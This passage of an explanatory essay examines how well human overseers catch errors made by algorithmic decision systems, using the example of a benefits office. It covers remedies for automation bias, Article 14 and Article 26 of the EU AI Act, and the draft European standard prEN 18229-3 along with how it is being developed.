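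The researchers also interviewed some participants, who saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They wanted more guidance on when to override a recommendation and more feedback on whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) therefore recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

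### Which remedies work

Tests can also check remedies, several of which have worked less well than they sound. Sterz and colleagues find that training overseers and showing them confidence scores have inconsistent benefits. According to RSNA, the society that publishes *Radiology*, Dratsch nevertheless suggested showing users the probability of each output, teaching them how the system reaches its results, and making them feel accountable. The mammogram experiment did not test these ideas.

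Explanations can even do harm. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. They chose significantly worse treatments when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. A caseworker might likewise accept a refusal more readily if the screen shows "income above limit", even when the system has misread the income.

General knowledge about AI doesn't solve the problem either. Sánchez cites a trial in which doctors trained in AI literacy were still misled by wrong advice. More specific training may do better, since the EDPS reports research in which direct exposure to a system's failures reduced automation bias.

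Another promising option is for overseers to record their own judgments before seeing the tool's, as suggested for the Durham police. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites experiments in which this improved the combined decisions. It takes longer, though, because the overseer does the whole task rather than checking the tool's answer, and the benefits caseworker could not do that in four minutes.

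A second reviewer would do little to fix bad oversight. If two caseworkers each catch 10% of errors and work independently, together they catch 19%. Adding a reviewer helps more when oversight is already decent. If each catches 60%, together they catch 84%. The gain is smaller if both overlook the same errors.

An office should repeat its tests, since overseers may lose skills. Sánchez reviews a study of doctors performing colonoscopies without AI. They found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before they began using AI routinely, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods, so something else that changed between them may explain the drop. Still, the result is a good reason to periodically test some overseers without the system's help.

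### Green's proposal to prove it first

Green argues that governments should not rely on human oversight until they have evidence that it works. He surveyed 41 policies and policy documents on government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". He argues that all three approaches assume people can oversee algorithms reliably, which most of the research suggests they can't.

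London police using live facial recognition judged the system's matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which led to more detention and sometimes to larger racial disparities. But Green acknowledges that child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

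The second flaw, according to Green, is that human oversight makes bad algorithms seem acceptable. A government can praise an algorithm for being more accurate than people, then point to the people overseeing it when someone worries about its errors. If officials don't trust an algorithm without frequent overrides, he thinks they should improve it or stop using it. The benefits system gets 20% of its recommended refusals wrong, so on this view the office should repair the system before worrying about the caseworker's hit rate.

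Green's alternative has two stages. First, an agency explains in writing why the algorithm is suitable for the decision and gives evidence that the planned oversight works. Then the public or an elected body reviews the explanation, and the agency may use the algorithm only if they approve. The evidence on oversight would come in three steps:

1. Developers test the arrangement on ordinary people, which is quick and cheap, to find obvious problems and possible remedies.
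2. They test it on practitioners, still outside real decisions.
3. After adoption, the agency keeps collecting data, for example on whether staff override recommendations more often for one racial group than another.

This would have exposed the benefits office's problem before anyone lost money. I also think the order of the steps is sensible, although the aneurysm study suggests that results from beginners may not apply to experts.

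It is harder to decide what to do when the oversight fails the test but the old process was worse. Suppose caseworkers would get 50 of the same 200 claims wrong without the system, but only 38 are wrong with the system and its weak oversight. This arrangement would fail because Green wants evidence both that the algorithm improves human decisions and that people can perform the oversight expected of them. It would be a pity to go back to 50 errors for that reason. The office might instead acknowledge that the process is mostly automated and rely on other safeguards, such as quick appeals. Green allows mostly automated decisions where an algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, but disability claims often need a lot.

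More accurate oversight also can't settle whether an agency should use an algorithm at all. A city that thinks police facial recognition violates people's rights will still think so if officers get better at rejecting false matches. Green worries that good oversight would make such systems harder to oppose.

### When people disagree about what an error is

All these calculations need a right answer. Whether a payslip shows £900 or £1,900 is easy to check, but fairness has several definitions that an organisation cannot always satisfy at once. Langer and colleagues therefore say that measuring how well overseers detect unfairness first requires choosing a standard of fairness.

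Suppose the benefits system refuses recent immigrants more often than other claimants because more of them lack old employment records, and the caseworker overturns ten of these refusals. These may be ten hits if fairness means similar refusal rates for both groups, but they are ten false alarms if it means applying the same document rules to everyone. The same decisions could therefore give the caseworker a good or a very poor d', depending on the definition of fairness.

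The Joint Research Centre's experiment has a version of this problem. Removing gender and nationality lowered its lending model's accuracy from about 92% to 85%. A banker who followed the generic AI might therefore have chosen a better borrower and still have discriminated.

An office can test caseworkers for inconsistent treatment that few people would defend, without settling which decision is right. For example, it could give them pairs of invented claims that differ only in the claimant's nationality, and check whether they treat both the same way.

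### Tests and ordinary working days

Overseers may behave differently in a test than in ordinary work. Half of the mammograms in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) came from women with cancer, whereas ordinary screening in the Swedish trial found cancer in about one woman in 200. Researchers include many cancers because the test would otherwise take too long, but a radiologist who keeps finding cancer may start to look harder or to see cancer where there is none. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues designed their study partly to examine this effect.

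The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw its relevance to their work, but some doubted details such as the choice of applicant characteristics and whether an AI could rate an interview. A laboratory also doesn't reproduce workplace conditions such as handling a two hundredth claim in a month or having a manager who dislikes overrides. Planting errors in everyday work is more realistic, provided the errors are rare enough. The office should tell staff that it plants errors, but not which claims contain them, because secret tests could make caseworkers distrust every file and their manager.

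Some failures also can't be detected by looking at one case at a time. Sánchez describes a widely used system for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that turned out to distinguish poorly between patients who had it and those who didn't. Doctors can notice an absurd prediction about one patient, but routine use had not revealed the system's poor overall performance. Testing the doctors would not have revealed it either, because detecting it required comparing the predictions with what happened to many patients.

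### Cost, and the other reasons for having a person there

Small firms would find much of this difficult. Langer, Lazar and Baum point out that many of these firms have no compliance department, and worry that uncertainty about the rules could stop such firms from using AI at all. A firm that screens 30 applicants a month and plants two errors among them would need 20 months to collect 40 results.

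The company that sells the screening tool could do most of the testing by recruiting a few hundred hiring managers from different customers, testing them once for each major version, and publishing the hit and false-alarm rates. The small firm would still have to check, perhaps by planting ten errors a year, that its own manager has as much time as the managers in the test. As the earlier calculation showed, ten errors are enough to discover that a manager catches almost nothing.

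The caseworker also has to divide those 13 hours between catching errors and other aims. Besides dignity and responsibility, AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, lists giving reasons, slowing a process down in useful ways and preserving jobs. A caseworker who catches only 10% of planted errors may still be very good at explaining refusals to upset claimants, which a test with planted errors doesn't measure.

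An office that keeps a caseworker for these reasons should say so. If it tells claimants that a person checks every refusal for mistakes, they will reasonably assume that this person catches more than four in 40.

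## Article 14 of the EU AI Act and the draft European standard

The EU's AI Act will limit the benefits office's freedom to decide how many errors its caseworker should catch. The Act classes systems that help decide who gets essential public benefits as high-risk, so Article 14 will require the company that sells the office its system to design it for human oversight. The office will have its own duties under Article 26. The 2019 guidelines already recommended much of this, but authorities will be able to enforce the Act.

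### Paragraphs 1 to 3: effective oversight during use

Paragraph 1 requires a provider to design a high-risk system, including with suitable interface tools, so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. Adjusting a system before launch could meet half of the 2019 definition of human-on-the-loop, but would not be enough to meet this requirement.

The period of use can last for years, though, so the paragraph does not obviously require that someone be able to step in at every moment. For example, an insulin pump might adjust a patient's dose every five minutes, day and night. Nobody can check each dose, but a nurse who reviews the week's doses and changes the pump's limits is arguably overseeing it during use.

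Under paragraph 2, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. This aim favours spending the caseworker's 13 hours a month on catching wrongful refusals rather than on signing letters so that somebody is responsible for them. But dignity is also a fundamental right in the EU, and the office could argue that phoning claimants protects it.

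The paragraph also covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", so a provider that knows many offices allow four minutes per claim probably also has to plan for caseworkers who don't read every page.

Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures that are "commensurate" with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the software could block a letter until the caseworker has opened the claimant's documents, or the provider could tell the office to have a colleague decide 20 claims again each month. The second measure costs the provider almost nothing, which gives it a reason to leave work to its customers. The paragraph does not clearly require a provider to build in every measure it could.

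In *'Human oversight' in the EU artificial intelligence act*, Enqvist (2023) asked what people should oversee, when, and who should do it under the Commission's 2021 proposal, and found that the proposal left much of this to the provider. The final Act still does, but Article 26 added a duty for the organisation using a system to assign competent overseers.

### Paragraph 4: five abilities

The provider must supply the system so that overseers can do five things. The examples below are for the benefits office.

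- Understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation. The caseworker should know, for instance, that the system often misreads handwritten payslips.
- Remain aware of automation bias.
- Interpret the output correctly. A score of 87 could mean an 87% chance that the claimant is ineligible, or only that the claim looks more doubtful than 87% of others.
- Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
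- Intervene in the system's operation or stop it, with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". If claims automatically became refusals after 30 days without a decision, stopping the system would not be safe for claimants.

An inspector can test the last two abilities on the product itself, for example by checking whether the button stops the letters. The first three depend largely on what the overseer knows and thinks, so the inspector would have to question or test people.

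As in the 2019 definitions, these are only abilities, so the provider would not have broken paragraph 4 if a caseworker never used them.

The provider also only has to enable these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate". This is sensible for some systems, since a stop button adds little to a program that ranks CVs only when a recruiter runs it. But a provider could use the same words to justify not explaining the program's scores. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* warns that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, particularly if auditors accept explanations the company came up with afterwards.

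### Can anyone enforce awareness?

Automation bias is a concept from psychology, which makes it unusual in a product law. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the legal meaning of the duty to enable awareness of it. They doubt that the duty will be easy to enforce, and question whether the Act should require awareness instead of directly regulating the risk that people rely too much on a system.

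An authority could interpret "aware" in different ways. If the caseworker only has to have heard of automation bias, a slide in a training course and a signed attendance sheet are enough. If the caseworker has to keep it in mind, the authority could ask about it six months later. Neither check would show whether the caseworker resists the bias, since someone could explain it perfectly and still miss 36 of 40 wrong refusals. An authority could measure resistance by planting errors, but paragraph 4 doesn't clearly require the provider to achieve any particular result.

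Laux and Ruschemeier also object to how the Act divides responsibility. The provider has the awareness duty, but many causes of automation bias lie in the workplace. The provider can put a warning on the screen, while the office decides how many claims the caseworker handles and whether anyone gets into trouble for overturning a refusal. They suggest that harmonised standards should refer to current research on automation bias and that both providers and deployers should be accountable.

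This criticism seems right, though awareness has some value. A caseworker who knows about the bias can make a better case to the manager for more time. But a legal test based on awareness risks rewarding the easiest measure, which is a warning on the screen.

### Paragraph 5: two people for a face match

The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares faces in a railway station with a list of wanted people. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

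The word "separately" matters a lot. Suppose the system produces 40 wrong matches a month, and a reviewer working alone wrongly confirms 30% of them. If two reviewers work independently, both will confirm about 9% of the wrong matches, affecting between three and four people a month. If the second reviewer can see the first one's answer and goes along with 80% of the wrong confirmations, that rises to 24%, or nearly ten people. Both arrangements have two reviewers, but an inspector could tell them apart by checking whether the second reviewer's screen shows the first one's answer.

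The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border authorities are likely to be among the main users of these systems, so the clearest oversight rule in the Act may not apply where people need it most. Some other limits remain. For example, when police search recorded footage, they may not base a decision that has adverse legal effects on someone solely on the system's output.

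### Article 26: what the office itself must do

Article 14 concerns the system and its provider, so it can do little about a manager who allows four minutes per claim. The deployer's duties are in Article 26. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page requires the office to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The office must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. It must tell claimants that it is using a high-risk system in decisions about them.

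The requirement of "necessary support" is probably the best argument against the four minutes, since a caseworker with no time to read a file hardly has the support to oversee anything. But the article does not mention time, and it leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when carrying out the provider's oversight measures. If the provider's instructions specify 20 minutes per file, an inspector could argue that the office is ignoring them, and the office could reply that staffing is its own business. The inspector seems to have the better argument, because the article preserves this freedom for the purpose of carrying out the measures, but a court may have to decide.

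The duty to monitor could discourage offices from testing their oversight. If the office has reason to think that the system may present a serious risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. An office that plants errors and finds that its caseworker misses 90% of them might then have to switch the system off, while one that never tests may have no reason to suspect a risk. An authority could reduce this incentive by treating a failure to do any testing as poor monitoring.

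Banks, by contrast, fulfil the general monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law, so an inspector would have to consult those rules to find out how closely a bank must monitor its credit scoring.

The table shows how much has changed since 2019 for someone assessing a high-risk system.

| Question | 2019 guidelines | AI Act | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
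| Who chooses the measures? | Not specified | The provider, before the system goes on the market | Which measures are "commensurate" with the risk |
| Who oversees? | "A human" | People the deployer assigns | How much competence, training and support is "necessary" |
| Can they reject an output? | Possibly, under human-in-command | They must be able to disregard, override or reverse it, "as appropriate" | Whether they have time to judge it |
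| Can they stop the system? | A question in the pilot list | Through a stop button or similar procedure, "as appropriate" | How quickly it must stop |
| What records must the deployer keep? | No fixed period | Automatic logs, for at least six months | Whether the logs show what the overseer did |
| Who can enforce this? | Nobody | National authorities, the EU's AI Office for some systems, and courts | How they will interpret "effectively" |

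An inspector could therefore find the benefits office in breach if nobody had the authority to overturn a refusal, or if it deleted its logs after a month. That is progress, but an office with a trained caseworker, a working override and complete logs could still miss nine in ten wrongful refusals. To find a breach there, the inspector would have to argue about the meaning of words such as "necessary".

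The July 2026 amendment weakened the Act's general rule on training. The new Article 4 requires providers and deployers to support their staff's AI literacy, but not to guarantee "any specific level" for any individual. The amendment kept the stricter duty for overseers. Under the amended Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, deployers must still assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence", so they can't use the weaker general rule to excuse an incompetent overseer.

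### How a standard turns a duty into criteria

Since 1985, the EU has put "essential requirements" in laws and left the technical details to standards. For the AI Act, the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts them, and the public can comment on the drafts. The Commission then reviews each finished standard and decides whether to cite it in the Official Journal. Once a standard is cited, providers who follow it are presumed to comply.

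Article 14 requires a way to bring the system to a halt in a safe state, such as a stop button. A standard can add what to examine, what level suffices and what evidence counts. In a hypothetical test, a tester could press the button 20 times while the system processes 1,000 claims. The system would pass if it sent no letter within five seconds of any press and lost no claims.

Even with the standard, the assessor may not be independent. For most high-risk uses on the Act's list, including public benefits, the provider assesses its own system before selling it. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems may need an outside assessor. An authority can still check the provider's work later.

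In its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman in February 2026, the European Commission explained how it will review the finished standards. Its checklist calls for clear requirements that leave no room for arbitrary choices, and for reproducible tests that can show compliance objectively. The ethics guidelines lack almost exactly these qualities.

But the checklist also says that requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. This makes sense for most products, but it is a serious limitation for human oversight, which depends heavily on the overseer's training and workload. The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC covers Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43, but not Article 26, so a standard written under this request would not explain how the benefits office can meet its own duties.

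The standard could still influence the office indirectly, through the provider's instructions for use, which Article 26 requires deployers to follow. In *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), the electrotechnical association VDE expected the standard to cover what the provider must put in these instructions, including the competence that the deployer's overseers need. A provider that has tested its system with caseworkers could write that they need two days of training and 20 minutes per file, but it might hesitate if a competitor's instructions required only half a day and five minutes.

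### What the draft standard covers

When VDE published its article in February 2026, the committee planned to cover oversight, logging and transparency together in Part 1 of the standard EN 18229. By August, oversight had its own part, the draft prEN 18229-3. DIN sells the draft from €105.20 and publishes its table of contents for free. The headings show which subjects the draft covers, but not what levels it requires, if any.

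An early clause covers risk scenarios and a "reaction timeframe", presumably the time between the first sign of trouble and the harm. Recording this time would be useful. If a wrong insulin dose becomes dangerous after 30 minutes and a nurse typically takes 45 minutes to respond to an alarm, the planned oversight will usually fail, however skilled the nurse is.

The next clauses cover cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, and "overload and conflict". The first matters because the 2019 guidelines left open whether anyone should use a dangerous system that nobody can stop in time. If the final standard requires other safeguards in such cases, an assessor could at least check for them. The benefits caseworker's problem is overload, so the clause on it could be one of the most useful in the document.

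The draft distinguishes three categories of measures: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. In a hospital, a doctor might review last week's outputs, respond when the system raises an alarm, or watch a screen throughout an operation. These categories are easier to test than the 2019 approaches because it is clearer what evidence to collect for each. An assessor could examine the sample the doctor reviewed, measure the doctor's response to a test alarm, or count how often the doctor looks away from the screen.

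The benefits caseworker is harder to place under the headings. The caseworker approves every refusal after the system has produced it but before the claimant receives it. This could count as retrospective review, but that name better fits a review of decisions that have already taken effect. The difference matters to the claimant, who may miss a rent payment before a later review corrects a mistaken refusal.

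Another clause sets conditions for leaving oversight measures to the deployer and has a heading on "limitations on residual risk". The heading suggests that a provider is not allowed to pass all the remaining risk on to its customers, which would address the incentive in Article 14(3).

The draft has one heading for awareness of automation bias and another for testing for it, so the committee evidently did not think awareness was enough. But according to DIN's table of contents, the two clauses together take up less than a page. Designing a good test means deciding how many errors to plant, which overseers to recruit and how many errors they may miss. A clause that short could require the provider to make and document these decisions, or refer to another document, but it can hardly explain how to make them all.

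The draft has separate requirements for functions to disregard, override and reverse an output, and for the transition to a safe state. Article 14 lists the first three together without explaining the difference. On a natural reading, a caseworker disregards a recommendation by deciding the claim as if it did not exist, overrides it by replacing "refuse" with "grant", and reverses it by undoing a refusal that has already gone out. Reversal is the hardest to build, because the software would have to restart the payments, work out the arrears and perhaps correct a record it has already sent to another agency. It is helpful to require each function separately, because a provider could easily build a good override button and no way to reverse anything.

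The draft spends more than two pages on remote biometric identification, covering technical ways to prevent anyone from using an unreviewed match, ways to keep the reviewers independent of each other, and the reviewers' competence. The committee had an easier job here because the Act already requires separate confirmation by two people.

The public enquiry is over, but the committee still has to deal with the comments and agree on a final version, so any of these clauses may change.

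### The international standard

ISO and IEC are also drafting a document on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105. In 2025 it was a committee draft, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* At that stage, national standards bodies still comment on the content. Companies that sell worldwide would probably prefer to follow one international standard rather than both an international and a European one.

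ISO/IEC 42105 may not satisfy EU law, even once it is finished. The Commission examined whether ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard on managing AI, could cover the Act's duty to have a quality management system. It decided that the standard was unsuitable because the two texts use "risk" in different senses and their management systems have different aims. A similar problem could arise for oversight. Under an international standard, the main risk of wrongfully refusing a claim might be a lawsuit, while the Act is meant to protect the claimant.

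### Late standards and later deadlines

The Commission made its first request to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, before the Act was final, with a deadline of April 2025. After they missed it, the Commission updated the request in June 2025 and extended the deadline to August, according to the European Parliament, but they missed that deadline as well.

These delays were one reason why the European Parliament and Council postponed the duties for high-risk systems in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, sets out the new dates:

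- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed areas such as employment, education and access to essential services.
- 2 August 2028 for systems in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

The benefits system belongs to the first group, but the office may have longer to comply. Systems already on the market before a cut-off date are generally exempt from the new duties until their design changes significantly. In its draft guidelines of May 2026, the Commission notes that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Article 14 may therefore not help a claimant who is wrongly refused benefits next year.

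Article 14 may never apply in full to some products. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where product laws already give equivalent protection, so that it can limit duties under the AI Act, including the oversight duty. The amendment also moved machinery to a group of products that mostly follow their own laws, and the Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028. People who work beside a robot should then have similar protection, but assessors will have to look for it in the machinery rules.

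The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) help providers work out whether the Act's main duties apply to them. As the law firm Arthur Cox highlights, a provider cannot avoid the high-risk category by having a person make the final decision. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, meaningful human involvement takes a decision outside the rule on automated decisions. The benefits system would therefore remain high-risk under the AI Act whether the caseworker spent an hour on every claim or only clicked "confirm".

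The classification guidelines do not explain how much oversight is enough. The Commission promises further guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of providers and deployers. These further guidelines may matter more to the benefits office than prEN 18229-3, because a standard can say little about the caseworker's workload. They could, for example, say whether "necessary support" includes enough time to read the file. The classification guidelines are not binding, as the Commission points out, and only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A national authority would still find it hard to ignore a clear example from the Commission.

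### Who should decide how much is enough?

A standard on human oversight involves both technical questions and questions about values. Suppose JTC 21 wanted to set a minimum share of wrongful refusals that a benefits caseworker must catch. Researchers could find that a caseworker catches 10% when spending four minutes on each claim and 90% when spending 25 minutes. For the office's 200 claims a month, the work would take 13 hours at the faster pace and 83 at the slower one. Whether the public should pay for the extra 70 hours so that 32 more people get their benefits is a political question, and expertise in software doesn't help much in answering it.

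Galvagna (2023) argues in *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and the legitimacy to make such decisions about fundamental rights. Asked about this in January 2025, the European Commission (2025) acknowledged that combining fundamental rights with product safety rules "might appear as a new challenge".

The committee also works largely in private. All its ongoing projects are subject to confidentiality requirements, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The committee's code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's identities and employers. Outsiders can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, but they can't read the minutes to find out why the committee chose a particular clause.

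The makeup of the committee is unclear. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members. According to Euronews (2025), 55% of them represented companies or consultancies and only 9% civil society. The Commission cites a questionnaire by the committee's task group on inclusiveness, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the respondents. Both counts may have been made in good faith, since an academic who also advises companies could appear in either group, and people who answer a questionnaire may differ from those who don't. Outsiders can't resolve the disagreement, because the committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert.

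The campaign group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. In an April 2026 letter to the Commission, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the Ombudsman noted that the Court of Justice had found an overriding public interest in access to approved harmonised standards, but had not ruled on agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The Commission considered that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell the standards.

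In a decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman found no maladministration. The Ombudsman concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that its review of the finished standards was meaningful. But the Ombudsman also encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make these bodies more open. A press notice two days later was titled *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

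There is a good case for leaving much of the work to experts. The Commission argues that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes highly technical knowledge, and that companies should take part because they are the main users of those specifications. A parliament would probably write a poor test for a stop button and take years to correct it. Consumer groups and trade unions also have representatives on the committee, and some receive EU money for their work on standards.

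In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the committee's drafts and found problems with their scope and level of detail. After the Commission cites a standard, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object to it. These checks work better for catching a standard that falls short of the law than for choosing between two levels the law allows. If Article 14 permits both a 60% and a 90% catch rate, the Commission has no clear reason to reject the lower one.

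So the argument from expertise is strong for test methods but much weaker for the level that an overseer must reach. The committee could specify how to plant errors and calculate the results, and a public authority could set the minimum for benefits claims after hearing from claimants and offices. The Act allows the Commission to write "common specifications" if the standards are inadequate. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to do so, though it might reconsider if a finished standard were deficient.

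Publishing the minutes would let a claimants' charity see whether the committee chose a low catch rate because higher ones proved impossible or because they were expensive. It would not make the committee more representative, and some experts might speak less freely. Adach (2026) reports in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* that the Commission has proposed a regulation to replace the one governing European standardisation, so the Parliament and the member states could require more openness by law.
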